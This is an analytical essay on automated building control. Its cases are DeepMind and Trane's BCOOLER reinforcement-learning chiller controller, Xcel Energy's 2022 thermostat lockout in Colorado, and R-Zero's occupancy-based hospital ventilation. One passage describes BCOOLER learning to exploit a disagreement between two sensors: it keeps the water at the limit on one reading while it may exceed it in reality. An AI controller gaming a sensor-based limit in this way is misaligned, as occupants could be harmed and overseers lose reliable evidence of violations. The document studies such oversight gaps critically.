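Most of these protect the plant even when nobody is watching, but the override works only if a person first notices a problem. Gamble and Gao call the operators' ability to leave AI control at any time the most important protection, yet none of the others explains to an operator why the controller has chosen an action.

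During a tornado watch in the American Midwest, Google's software changed a cooling plant's settings in a way that experienced operators found counterintuitive. After looking more closely, they concluded that the change saved energy in those conditions, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), which relayed a report from Data Center Knowledge.

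Pellerzi describes much the same experience. The software starts to turn down a chiller, and the person watching wonders, "what is it doing?" Soon the fans and pumps speed up slightly and provide the same cooling with less power, because the software has accounted for the weather expected in two hours.

In both stories, the strange action turned out to be sensible. Operators who see this repeatedly will reasonably learn to wait. But waiting is the wrong response when the action is a mistake, and at first a mistake may look the same as a sensible action.

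### One control step

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains much more fully how such a controller works. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, to develop a version for commercial buildings called BCOOLER. Its core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, but BCOOLER controls more equipment.

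BCOOLER runs a chiller plant, which supplies a building's air-handling units with cold water. The chillers move heat from this water into a second loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors by evaporating some of the water in that loop. (The towers can also spread Legionella bacteria.)

Every five minutes, BCOOLER takes 50 measurements and has about a minute to choose 12 settings, including each chiller's water temperature, the flow through the pumps, and how many chillers, pumps and towers should run.

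The controller first generates possible actions, each a complete set of the 12 settings. Even a coarse grid would contain about 10 million combinations. Fifty-nine limits on the settings themselves reduce this to around 100,000, most of them close to the current settings. Software can enforce a limit on its own commands with certainty, as with the 17 °C floor in the Indiana house.

Limits on sensor readings are harder to enforce because the readings depend on what happens next. BCOOLER has 24 of these. For each candidate action, ten neural networks predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value that each limited reading will reach. The networks have the same design but different random starting points, so they tend to disagree about actions that are rare in the data. An action survives only if every reading with an upper limit passes this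 test:

> average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

For a lower limit, the margin works in the opposite direction. Suppose the water leaving the plant must not be warmer than 7.2 °C, and BCOOLER is comparing three actions. All the predictions here are invented:

| Action | Power | Highest water temperature | Standard deviation | Temperature plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
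| A | 400 kW | 7.0 °C | 0.3 °C | 7.3 °C | discard |
| B | 415 kW | 6.9 °C | 0.1 °C | 7.0 °C | keep |
| C | 430 kW | 6.5 °C | 0.1 °C | 6.6 °C | keep |

Action A uses the least power, and the average prediction for it is within the limit, but BCOOLER discards it because the networks' predictions differ too much. BCOOLER would then normally choose B, so the margin for uncertainty adds 15 kW to the power used in this step.

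In 95% of steps, BCOOLER picks the surviving action with the lowest predicted energy use, after applying a similar penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5%, about 14 times a day, it collects new data by trying an action that looks promising but uncertain. These experiments happen in a working plant, but the actions must pass the same filter. The BMS then runs its own checks and can change the action before passing it to the equipment.

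The filter does not let energy savings outweigh a violation, as a soft constraint usually would. It is not a hard constraint in the usual sense either, because its protection depends on how accurate the predictions are.

Those predictions can fail in ways that the margin does not cover. The standard deviation measures how much the networks' predictions differ from each other, not how wrong they are. Ten networks trained on data from the same faulty sensor could produce predictions that are close together but wrong.

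An early version of the model had a worse problem. Its networks learned to predict the readings without using many of the settings, because the old rules had kept those settings constant. The average error was low, but a filter that uses such a model is almost useless because the model predicts the same readings for safe and dangerous actions.

Luo and colleagues found this by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They then restricted each network's inputs and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, discarding about ten times as much data collected under the old rules. BCOOLER's experiments had a safety benefit as well as a risk, because the model needed varied data to learn what its actions do.

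The 15-minute forecast also misses slower problems. Another limit prevents chillers from switching on and off more often than every two hours, so turning one off is safe only if the remaining ones can cope for that long. The engineers wrote rules for this decision instead of leaving it to the learned model. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* proposes a learned alternative, with separate controllers for settings that can change often and those that can change only every few hours.

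### Two plants on alternate days

The first trial took place at a university, where one plant cooled several buildings. The second was in a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, and BCOOLER and Trane's existing rules controlled the plant on alternate days.

Alternating days gave both controllers similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions could still affect the results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and weighted the differences by how much time the plant spent at each combination of temperature and load. This design is much stronger than Google's 2018 comparison with past performance.

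BCOOLER saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. The engineers had tuned the existing rules before the trials, so the savings might be larger at a typical plant. But everyone who wrote the paper worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, and they presented it at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

BCOOLER's reward counted only the chiller plant's energy. If the plant supplies warmer water, fans elsewhere in the building may use more energy, which the reward would not include. Khabbazi and Kircher found a similar problem when they measured savings in only part of a building.

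The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller has fewer choices on hot days because the equipment runs close to its maximum capacity. Occupants also need cooling most on those days, so a saving averaged over three months gives little information about the hours when a failure would matter most.

Part of the savings came from removing waste. The old rules held the water returning from the cooling towers at a fixed setpoint, while BCOOLER often chose a colder one. The towers then used more power, but the chillers saved more than that, and the occupants lost nothing. At other times, BCOOLER raised the chilled water temperature towards its upper limit. This saves energy but leaves less margin below the limit, and warmer water also removes less moisture from the air. The published results don't separate the savings from these two sources.

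Luo and colleagues write that occupants remained as comfortable as before because BCOOLER respected the limits set by the building managers. They infer this from the plant's limits and report no room temperatures or survey of occupants. Such data would be especially useful for the clinic, where patients may tolerate heat less well than shoppers do.

A comparison from one of the two trials shows that BCOOLER kept the 24 readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules, which also broke some of the limits. So switching to BCOOLER apparently did not make violations much more common. But an average over months can hide a severe violation, just as a kelvin-hour total can, and matching the old rules is reassuring only if those rules were safe.

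### Limits nobody had written down

Before the trials, the engineers needed a list of everything the controller must avoid. Facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but they found it very difficult to list all the problem situations in advance, especially as exact inequalities. They had never needed such a list because the old rules did roughly the same thing every day, and a person could step in when something looked odd.

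Penalties were no easier, and Luo and colleagues found specific values for them "very hard to elicit". A manager would have had to say, for example, how many kilowatt-hours it was worth using to avoid ten minutes of slightly warm water, and then do the same for 23 other readings. The team asked for limits instead.

Each limit had to be an inequality. A simple one might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42 °F (5.6 °C) or require a sensor to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) over the forecast period. To keep the task manageable, each limit on a reading could apply to only one sensor, and the controller's actions had to be able to affect that sensor's reading. But the limit could depend on other readings, and some limits became complicated.

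One real formula for the maximum water temperature starts with a value that falls in a straight line as another reading rises, and levels off at both ends. It then adds three degrees and applies a cap. With invented numbers, the value might fall from 10 °C when it is 15 °C outdoors to 6 °C when it is 30 °C outdoors. At 22.5 °C outdoors, the limit would be 8 + 3 = 11 °C, unless the cap was lower. An experienced manager may sense that the water is too warm for the weather without having thought of that formula.

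The 59 limits on settings could also contradict one another. In a hypothetical plant with two chillers, one limit might require both to run when the load is high, and another might forbid restarting a chiller within two hours of stopping it. If one chiller stops just before the load rises, no action satisfies both limits. Similar conflicts left BCOOLER with no permitted action several times in the trials, and it then handed the plant back to the written rules.

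Luo and colleagues describe revising the limits with Trane and the facility managers. When BCOOLER had no allowed actions left, they traced which limits were in conflict and worked out which ones the plant needed. They also regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules had led to an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it, so the team relaxed those limits. They corrected other limits that were so tight that both controllers kept breaking them.

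These methods are good at finding limits that are too strict, but they are much less likely to reveal missing ones. A missing limit doesn't leave the controller without actions or show up as a violation, so somebody has to recognise the bad situation, by which time the building may already be in it. All the faulty limits that Luo and colleagues give as examples were too strict. This may mean that the original list was thorough, but the methods could also have missed a gap.

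Relaxing a limit because the old rules used to break it is reasonable but not entirely safe. The old rules may have broken it for a few minutes on a few days. If running past the old limit saves energy, an optimising controller may do so whenever it can, for hours at a time.

Facility managers, Trane and Google's engineers negotiated the limits, and the paper does not mention consulting the clinic's staff or the residents of the flats. In a mixed building, a nurse may know best that a certain room must stay cool. Such consultation would hardly matter in a data centre, because servers have published temperature ratings and all belong to the operator.

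### When two thermometers disagree

A limit on a reading protects people only if the sensor is accurate. In one case, the water leaving the plant had to measure 45 °F (7.2 °C) or lower at the main supply sensor. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main one, so a chiller setpoint of 45 °F produced water that measured 43 °F at the main sensor. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F (8.3 °C), which brought the main reading up to exactly 45 °F.

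Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because the controller had corrected for a badly calibrated sensor. That is correct if the main sensor was the accurate one. If the chiller's sensor was accurate, the water was too warm, at 47 °F, and the system recorded no violation. BCOOLER had no way to determine from the disagreement alone which sensor was accurate, and its reward favoured the warmer water in both cases.

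An operator would have seen a setpoint of 47 °F beside a limit of 45 °F, which looks like a mistake. To decide whether to override the setpoint, the operator would have needed the readings from both sensors and the date each was last calibrated.

The team found many other faults in the data, including sensors stuck at one value, sudden jumps and physically impossible readings. Some sensors used different units from the limits that applied to them, which can disable a limit completely. For example, water measured in degrees Celsius will never reach a limit of 45 intended as Fahrenheit. When a reading was missing for a short time, the system filled the gap with an earlier value. This keeps the controller running but hides the gap from anyone who sees only the filled-in data.

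Automatic checks caught many of these faults. Engineers found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or noticing that the plant had stopped accepting its commands. The plant returned to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the allowed margin or produced no action. Google's team and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off whenever either was uncomfortable with its recommendations.

A person at Trane had to flip a switch to turn AI control back on. This is sensible because the plant can leave AI control within minutes, while returning to it gives someone a reason to ask why it left. But the arrangement depends on experts being available, and a care home with one part-time maintenance manager would have far fewer of them than a trial run by three large companies.

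### Since the trials

Google still used machine learning to run its cooling plants in 2025. Google's Pellerzi recalled savings of 15% to 40%, but stressed that he was reluctant to give numbers. For the commercial version, Luo and colleagues report only the two three-month trials, which are too short to show how it would perform over several years.

Uptime Institute says in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that the 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. Efficiency gains also don't necessarily reduce a company's total energy use. Axios reports in *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) that Google's data centres are becoming more efficient, but that its electricity use reached a record in 2025 because its AI infrastructure grew faster than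 its efficiency improved.

Having to specify limits makes wider use in occupied buildings harder. Luo and colleagues write that large-scale deployment depends on greatly reducing the engineering and problem definition needed at each new site. A checklist they made at the first site sped up data preparation at the second, but a building's limits depend on its own equipment and occupants.

One of their suggestions is to let people teach the controller through direct feedback. This would suit facility managers, who can judge a situation much more easily than write a formula for it. If they judged simulated situations, they might find some missing limits before the real building reached them, provided the simulator included whatever made those situations dangerous.

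## Home thermostats locked by a utility in Colorado, August 2022

On the hot afternoon of 30 August 2022, the electricity company Xcel Energy limited air conditioning in about 22,000 Colorado households for several hours, and residents could not change the setting on their thermostats. The companies running Google's cooling trials, by contrast, could switch the software off whenever they were uncomfortable with its decisions.

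Xcel decided to cut demand, and software passed the command to thousands of thermostats, without a learned controller. The case is still relevant to learned control because a learning system that managed demand would act through the same thermostats. If its designers rewarded it for the megawatts it cut and gave it no indoor temperature data, it could not take overheated homes into account either.

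### A power station fails on a hot day

Temperatures around Denver had reached the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32 °C) when Comanche 3, a 750-megawatt coal-fired unit in Pueblo, broke down. Hollie Velasquez Horvath, an Xcel vice president, blamed a "tube issue" and said the unit failed too quickly for the company to warn customers, according to Colorado Public Radio (2022).

Xcel used AC Rewards, its demand response programme for homes with smart thermostats. In demand response, customers reduce or shift their electricity use when the grid is short of supply, usually in return for payment. AC Rewards paid customers $100 to enrol and $25 a year, and in exchange Xcel could adjust their thermostats over the internet.

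Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada, near Denver. The thermostat displayed a message about an "energy emergency" and stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). He says in Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* that he could normally override such a message, but this time he could not.

The most alarming figure from that day, an indoor temperature of 88 °F (31 °C), comes from customers' posts on social media. Denver7 attributes it to some of the dozens of customers who complained and gives no independent measurement. Techdirt's *Colorado Residents Lose Control Of Their 'Smart' Thermostats* applies the figure to all 22,000 customers, which the original report does not support.

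With the thermostat at 78 °F, the air conditioner should keep running until the room cools to 78 °F, so an 88 °F house also needs explaining. The air conditioner may have been too small for the weather, as a reader suggested under the Techdirt article, or the hot room may have been upstairs, far from the thermostat.

How hot a home gets could also depend on how Xcel controls the air conditioner. Xcel Energy's terms for Minnesota customers, which it filed with South Dakota's regulator in 2019, allow two methods. Xcel can raise the setpoint by a fixed amount, and the air conditioner still runs if the room gets warmer than the new setpoint. Or it can use duty cycling, which might stop the compressor for 15 minutes in every 30, however hot the room is. Talarico's locked setpoint suggests that Xcel used the first method in his case.

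News reports disagreed about what was new that day. Colorado Pols' *Big Government Is Not Taking Over Your Thermostat* (2022), a political blog post, said Xcel was apparently using the programme for the first time. KNSI (2022), a radio station, called it the first emergency in Colorado since the programme began. The lockout was new. Emmett Romine, another Xcel vice president, told Denver7 that it was the first time in six years that customers could not override their thermostats. Colorado Public Radio reported that Xcel had adjusted them 35 times before, and that customers could override the change every time.

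### Overrides as protection against heat

The consultancy Guidehouse had studied how customers used those overrides during the summer of 2020, in an evaluation attached to Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022). Xcel called 15 events that summer, each lasting four or six hours. Thermostats cooled homes a little more than usual for two hours before each event, then raised their setpoints by 4 °F (2.2 °C).

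Guidehouse surveyed customers after three of the events. Only 44% of respondents knew that an event had taken place. Of those who knew, 44% had opted out, or about 20% of all respondents. The vast majority of people who opted out had noticed their home getting warmer and had not relied on a notification.

In ordinary events, overrides gave the hottest homes some protection. A family that became too warm changed the setting and left the event, so nobody at Xcel needed to know how hot the house was. This protection was weakest for people who might not react, such as a resident with dementia or somebody asleep. On 30 August, when the thermostats were locked, everyone lost it. The homes probably hadn't been cooled in advance either, since Xcel says it had no time even to send a warning.

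Asking people about their comfort afterwards is a poor substitute for a temperature reading. Guidehouse also sent a "placebo" survey on a day without an event, and many respondents still reported a change in comfort. (The evaluation gives their share as "nearly half" in its summary and about 34% in the main text.)

Guidehouse advised Xcel to analyse indoor temperatures during events and to consider a temperature threshold if the programme did not already have one. In April 2022, less than five months before the lockout, Xcel said it would improve its analysis of setpoints and temperature thresholds that year, but it did not promise to set a limit. Xcel did not mention a limit in its statements to Denver7 and Colorado Public Radio after the lockout.

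A dispatcher would also have needed to know which homes were hot. The Minnesota terms let thermostat manufacturers share enrolment data and anonymised usage data with Xcel. Anonymised data can show that some homes overheat during events, but not which ones.

Residents could read the temperature but often did not know what was controlling it. Some participants in Guidehouse's focus groups also used eco+, a feature of ecobee thermostats that adjusts the setpoint to save energy. They could not tell its adjustments from Xcel's, which frustrated them.

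### How much power the lock saved

Xcel's case for the lockout is that it may have prevented blackouts. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), written for Colorado's legislature, explains that electricity supply and demand must match at every moment, and that a mismatch can damage equipment or cause long outages. As a last resort, utilities cut power to one area after another in rolling blackouts.

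A blackout is worse for a household than a setpoint of 78 °F because it stops the air conditioner and fans completely. It can also spoil refrigerated medicine and cut power to oxygen concentrators, as Empower Our Future (2025) warns. And it affects people who never agreed to give up anything. Xcel had 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado (WPXI, 2022), so fewer than 2% of them took part in the lockout, and Xcel was paying those who did.

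It is harder to tell whether the lockout prevented a blackout, because the company's statements in the two reports give neither the size of the shortfall nor the power that the thermostats saved. In 2025, an outside evaluation of a similar service, done for ecobee, found an average reduction of 0.65 kW per thermostat, with peaks above 1 kW. As a rough estimate, 22,000 homes saving 0.65 to 1 kW each would save 14 to 22 MW in total, or 2% to 3% of Comanche 3's capacity.

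The lock accounts for only part of this reduction in demand, since many customers would have stayed in the event anyway. If between 20% and 44% had opted out, as in Guidehouse's surveys, leaving the override available would have made Xcel's reduction roughly 3 to 10 MW smaller.

That is little compared with a 750 MW power station, but Xcel presumably covered most of the loss in other ways, and the last few megawatts of a shortfall can decide whether a blackout is necessary. The lock was very valuable if the grid was still 5 MW short, but it made people hot for very little benefit if the grid had a 100 MW surplus by then. Only Xcel could say which was closer to the truth.

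Xcel's $25 payment does not depend on any of this. In 2020, 15 events of four to six hours at 2.2 °C above the customer's own setpoint could have added up to between 133 and 200 kelvin-hours. The payment then comes to between 13 and 19 cents per kelvin-hour, ignoring the enrolment credit and any savings on the bill. The true rate was probably higher, because most rooms warm up gradually. The learning controller in the Indiana house deducted $3 from its reward for each degree-hour. Xcel pays the same $25 to a healthy couple who are out all afternoon and to somebody with heart failure who is at home.

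### What customers had agreed to

Romine stressed that customers had joined voluntarily because of the incentives, and Colorado Pols thought they should not have been surprised. The programme's web page, as TheBlaze quoted it after the lockout, told customers that they could opt out at any time but warned that system emergencies might on rare occasions cause an event they could not override.

Few people seem to have absorbed these details. When Guidehouse surveyed 54 customers soon after they enrolled in 2020, only 10% expected events during the hours given on the website, and more than half expected an adjustment of 2 or 3 °F instead of 4 °F. Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock the thermostat. He thought an emergency meant a danger to "life, limb", such as a massive wildfire.

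Enrolment can be even less deliberate. Techdirt reports that people in Houston woke up sweating in 2021 because the small print of a sweepstakes they had entered let their energy company control their thermostats. ecobee's newer service can reduce demand in every home that uses eco+, even if residents haven't separately signed up for a utility programme, though they can opt out of an event.

A deeper problem is that people consent months before the event, and a customer who is healthy in May may be recovering from surgery in August. The person who enrols also accepts the heat for everyone else in the house. The Minnesota terms ask customers to make a reasonable attempt to restrict other people's access to the thermostat. Customers can't quickly solve the problem by leaving the programme, and those who received a free thermostat may have to pay for it if they leave within two years.

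The same terms allow Xcel to refuse overrides only during a Level 2 alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, when a utility can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. They set no indoor temperature at which an event must stop and include no medical exemption. These are not the Colorado terms, but they show that Xcel could define danger to the grid precisely while leaving out danger to residents.

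### When indoor heat becomes dangerous

In a hot room, the heart works harder to send blood to the skin, where the body loses heat, and sweating removes water and salt. Older people sweat less and may not feel how hot they are. The risk of heat illness is also higher for infants, people with heart or kidney disease, and people taking certain medicines, including some diuretics and antipsychotics.

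Severe heat kills many people at home. The British Columbia Coroners Service counted 619 heat-related deaths in its 2022 review of the previous summer's heatwave. About 98% of the people were indoors when they died or fell fatally ill, two-thirds were 70 or older, and more than half lived alone. The heat lasted for days and most of the homes had no air conditioning, so the death toll is weak evidence of the danger of a few hours at 88 °F. But the deaths do show that older people and people who live alone need protection first.

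Health bodies have no single limit for indoor heat. The World Health Organization's 2018 housing guidelines recommend at least 18 °C in cold weather and protection from excess heat in hot weather, but set no maximum temperature. The US National Weather Service's heat index combines temperature with humidity. At 88 °F, its warnings range from caution to danger depending on humidity, as another reader noted under the Techdirt article. Colorado's air is usually dry, which puts the reported 88 °F towards the milder end.

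A laboratory trial by Meade, Akerman and colleagues (2024), *Effects of Daylong Exposure to Indoor Overheating on Thermal and Cardiovascular Strain in Older Adults*, comes closer to the conditions in these homes. Older volunteers spent eight hours at each of 22, 26, 31 and 36 °C, on separate days. They showed little extra strain at 26 °C, but their body temperature and heart rate were higher at 31 °C. The results support 26 °C as an upper limit for older people's homes.

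The locked setpoint was almost exactly 26 °C, but the hottest reported homes were at 31 °C. Xcel recommends a similar setting to everybody. In CBS News' *Xcel Energy offers advice to Coloradans on keeping energy bills low*, from June 2026, a company representative suggests 78 °F (about 26 °C) when people are at home. A house that stayed at the locked setpoint would have been safe for most residents. The danger was that rooms could be much hotter than the setpoint, which a dispatcher could not see from the setpoint alone.

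How quickly a room warms when cooling stops depends on the building. In a simple model, the gap between the room and the temperature it would eventually reach shrinks by the same proportion every hour:

> temperature after *t* hours = final temperature − (final − starting temperature) × e^(−*t*/τ)

The time constant τ is long for a heavy, well-insulated house and short for a light, leaky one. Suppose two homes start at 24 °C and would settle at 36 °C without cooling. After four hours, the home with a τ of 12 hours reaches 27.4 °C, while the one with a τ of four hours reaches 31.6 °C. The same command could therefore leave one family slightly warm and expose another to temperatures above the one that strained the volunteers.

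Recent evaluations could measure this, because smart thermostats record room temperature. The 2025 study for ecobee covered 11 events and more than 143,000 thermostats. The results ecobee publicised include power and participation, which averaged 73% of homes, but not indoor temperatures. High participation is weak evidence that people were comfortable, since fewer than half of the customers in Guidehouse's surveys knew about the event they had just been through.

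### Overrides and medical exemptions since 2022

O'Connor writes that Xcel issued an emergency alert in Colorado in August 2025 because of hot weather and another power plant outage, and that it now expects a shortage of generating capacity that it plans to cover partly with demand response.

Customers still cannot be sure they will keep control of their thermostats. In August 2026, a Colorado woman could not set hers below 79 °F during an AC Rewards event, according to KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026). The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) describes her video of the thermostat's message.

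Yet the programme's enrolment page, run by the demand response company EnergyHub, promises "complete control" and the right to opt out of any event at any time. Google's page for Xcel customers with Nest thermostats also says they can stop at any time by changing the temperature. It mentions "critical" events in a grid emergency but doesn't explain whether customers have the same right during those events. The 2022 page was much clearer about the exception.

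Other programmes are clearer with their customers. Before people enrol, Colorado Springs Utilities asks whether they will allow brief, small adjustments on days of high demand or in a system emergency. Customers of CPS Energy, a Texas utility, may leave an event at any time by adjusting the device (EnergyHub, 2026).

Households that override events can still lose money or be removed from a programme. Efficiency Works (2026), a programme in northern Colorado, may limit the yearly payment if a household takes part in fewer than a quarter of events. A regulator asked Xcel Energy why customers who could opt out should get a rebate at all. The company replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it tracks opt-outs and may remove people who abuse them. A frail person who overrides every event for good reason could look in that data like someone abusing opt-outs.

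Occupants may not use a free override if the thermostat wrongly suggests that it carries a penalty. In July 2026, Rosana Hernandez of Milwaukee County wanted to cool her house during an event run by the Wisconsin utility We Energies. Her thermostat displayed a warning that she might lose rewards, so she left it alone. About 20 minutes later it read 83 °F (28 °C). We Energies says in TMJ4's *Customers weigh comfort against savings in We Energies Smart Thermostat program* that customers can override without losing anything. The utility limits each adjustment to 4 °F, which would have raised her usual setting of 75 °F to 79 °F. Like the 17 °C floor in the Indiana house, this limit applies to the thermostat's setting and does not guarantee the room temperature.

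Medical protections in Colorado mostly concern the loss of electricity. According to Empower Our Future, a medical certificate gives customers extra notice of outages and temporary protection from disconnection over unpaid bills. Denver7 (2026) reports that Xcel also offers registered customers up to $10,000 towards a backup battery. Neither account mentions an exemption from thermostat events, so a person with a certificate might get a battery and still be unable to turn up the air conditioning during an emergency event.

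Xcel could close this gap by using its medical register to keep the override working in every registered home. If 1 in 20 enrolled homes were registered (a made-up figure for illustration) and all of them used the override, the grid would lose about 1 MW of the estimated 14 to 22 MW in savings. That loss seems worth accepting to protect the people most likely to be harmed.

A register would miss people who had never signed up or had only just fallen ill. To protect them, the thermostat could leave the event automatically when the room passed a set temperature. A Maryland programme already lets users choose how hot their home may get, according to BGR's *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Smart Thermostat*. The thermostat could apply such a limit without sending any temperature readings to the utility. But if the air conditioner was too small to cool the house, someone would still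 need to be alerted that the room was getting hotter.

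## Ventilation reduced by occupancy sensing at a children's hospital system

Software that reduces ventilation can raise people's risk of infection without anyone noticing, because they cannot feel whether the air contains a virus. By contrast, people in an overheated house can feel the heat, even if somebody has locked the thermostat.

R-Zero, a San Francisco company, sells software that adjusts ventilation to the number of people in a building. In June 2026, it published results from a children's hospital system's 521,000-square-foot (48,400 m²) facility, which had previously run its ventilation at fixed levels (R-Zero, 2026). The company reported 30% less HVAC energy use, 72% less excess airflow when few people were present, and 100% of occupants satisfied with the temperature. These are the seller's own figures, and *As AI Stresses the Grid, R-Zero Looks to Reduce HVAC Use* (Russo, 2026)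 calls the work an internal study.

### Offices inside a hospital

R-Zero's earlier case study, *Stanford Medicine Children’s Health cuts HVAC energy use 30% with AI-Driven optimization* (2025), names the hospital, in Palo Alto, California. According to the case study, R-Zero installed its system on four floors to stop over-ventilating administrative areas, which staff use only intermittently in the evenings and at weekends. The announcement could give the impression that software had reduced the air supply to sick children, but Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026) also places such results in "hospital administrative areas".

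The 521,000 square feet is the size of the whole hospital. It matches the building that *Displacement Ventilation Provides Cornerstone of Hospital Design* (Hans and Pappas, 2020) describes, which has intensive care units, 149 beds and 12 rooms for surgery and image-guided procedures. The results come from offices, so they are not evidence that the system is safe on a ward.

In the case study, sensors count the people in each space, and the BMS lowers the airflow once a space has been empty for 15 minutes. When somebody returns, the airflow goes back up. This control rule doesn't require machine learning, although R-Zero markets the product as "physical AI" that learns each building's patterns.

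### What 23,000 kWh can be 30% of

R-Zero gives the energy saving as 23,000 kWh. If that is 30%, the baseline was about 77,000 kWh, or 0.15 kWh per square foot. Hospitals use far more than this. Hans and Pappas report a yearly total of 179,000 Btu per square foot for the Palo Alto building, or about 52 kWh. For a typical American inpatient building, the U.S. Energy Information Administration gives 62,600 Btu for space heating and 28,600 Btu for ventilation. Applied to 521,000 square feet, these rates show how quickly a hospital would use the whole baseline:

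| Energy counted | kWh per square foot per year | Time to use 77,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the Palo Alto hospital | 52 | 1 day |
| Heating and ventilation, typical inpatient building | 27 | 2 days |
| Ventilation only, typical inpatient building | 8.4 | 6 days |

R-Zero's 30% savings can't be a share of the whole hospital's HVAC energy over any useful period. R-Zero must have measured a small part of the building, a short time, a small part of the HVAC energy (such as the fans), or some combination. Climate Control News mentions savings "within 60 days". If the measurement lasted 60 days, 77,000 kWh would have heated and ventilated about 18,000 square feet at the typical rate, or 3% of the building. If it covered only ventilation, the area would be about 56,000 square feet, or 11%. A hospital engineer quoted in the case study also says the savings were 30% "in some areas".

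The percentage may well be right for those areas, but it is misleading beside the hospital's total floor area. Even if the system saved 23,000 kWh every 60 days, its yearly savings would be about 0.5% of the hospital's annual energy use.

A saving this small would also be hard to find on a utility bill, because a slightly warmer month could change the bill by more. R-Zero says that it measured the results against a pre-project baseline under the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol, a common framework for estimating savings, and that it ties its fees to savings verified against bills. The case study instead says that R-Zero compares trends in the BMS data with the existing control sequences. R-Zero's *Prominent children’s hospital achieves 25% energy savings with HVAC optimization*, apparently an earlier version of the case study, gives 25% in the headline and "up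 to 30%" in the text.

The carbon figure also needs to be read carefully. R-Zero reports 9.72 metric tons of avoided CO₂, or 0.42 kg per kWh, roughly what a gas-fired power station emits. But Hans and Pappas write that all the building's electricity comes from renewable sources and that reclaimed waste heat supplies 88% of its heating and hot water. R-Zero probably multiplied the energy savings by a general emission factor for the grid.

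R-Zero's announcement describes the 72% as a reduction in "excess" airflow, while its case study describes it as a reduction in airflow. Suppose an almost empty office needs 100 m³/h and receives 500. Removing 72% of the excess leaves 212 m³/h, a 58% cut in total airflow.

R-Zero also reports that the system spent 66% of operating hours in its low-airflow mode, which Russo instead describes as a 66% reduction in operating hours. R-Zero's figure is plausible, because an office that people use for ten hours each weekday is empty for 70% of the week. An ordinary timetable might therefore have saved much of the same energy, but with sensors, someone who comes in on a Saturday still gets fresh air.

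### Satisfied with the temperature

A survey result of 100% satisfaction would be remarkable. Hans and Pappas calculated that 94% of patients and 90% of visitors would be satisfied with the temperature in the hospital's patient rooms, and the comfort standard they used recommends 80%. Climate Control News gives 99% for R-Zero's hospital areas. On another page, *Stanford Medicine Children's Health cuts HVAC energy 30%*, R-Zero explains comfort satisfaction as "zero complaints". If the 100% means that nobody complained, it is much weaker evidence than a survey in which everybody said they were comfortable.

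Air quality needs its own measurements, because even a perfect temperature survey doesn't cover it. An office can be at 22 °C while its air is stale or infectious, and people who have been in a stuffy room for a while often stop noticing the smell. European law has begun to require air quality measurements in some buildings.

### How much air the standards require

Most American ventilation rules build on standards from ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers. Its standards are voluntary until a government adopts them. Standard 62.1 covers ordinary buildings such as offices and schools, and the current edition dates from 2025, according to ASHRAE's *Standards 62.1 & 62.2*. It sets a minimum flow of outdoor air for each space:

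> outdoor air = (rate per person × number of people) + (rate per area × floor area)

The first part dilutes what people give off, and the second dilutes what furniture, carpets and other materials give off. For both offices and meeting rooms, the rates in ASHRAE (2025) are 2.5 litres per second (L/s) per person and 0.3 L/s per square metre. A 60 m² meeting room designed for 20 people would need:

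| People in the room | Outdoor air (L/s) | Outdoor air (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68 | 245 |
| 5 | 30.5 | 110 |
| 0, normal mode | 18 | 65 |
| 0, occupied standby | 0 | 0 |

A fixed system supplies 245 m³/h all day. An occupancy-based system (demand-controlled ventilation) switches between the rates in the table's rows as people come and go.

A room is in occupied standby when it is empty during hours when people might use it. Until about a decade ago, ASHRAE Standard 62.1 did not allow zero airflow in this mode. *ASHRAE Proposes Alternate Compliance Path for Existing Buildings in IAQ Standard* (ACHR News, 2014) reported a proposal to change this. The standard now lets outdoor airflow fall to zero in certain kinds of space, including offices and meeting rooms, if it resumes as soon as a sensor detects somebody. If several rooms share a ventilation zone, all of them must be empty (ASHRAE,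 2023).

The ventilation standard permits zero airflow during standby, but engineers also have to follow ASHRAE's energy standard, 90.1, which requires standby in many of these zones. Within five minutes of a zone entering standby, the system must relax the heating and cooling setpoints by at least 1 °F (0.5 °C) and shut off all supply air while the temperature is between them (ASHRAE, 2022).

R-Zero describes its low-airflow mode as "certified" and "ASHRAE-compliant". The mode can comply with ASHRAE's standards, but those standards state that the society does not certify the safety or performance of any product and that no one may imply it has approved one. As with the certified controller in the Moroccan simulation, a buyer should ask what "certified" covers.

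Standby also depends on the sensor. If it misses somebody working quietly in a corner, that person may get no outdoor air. Under ASHRAE's 2023 text, if a carbon dioxide sensor that controls ventilation fails, the system must supply the full amount of air for the number of people the room was designed for. An operator could sensibly apply the same rule to people-counting sensors.

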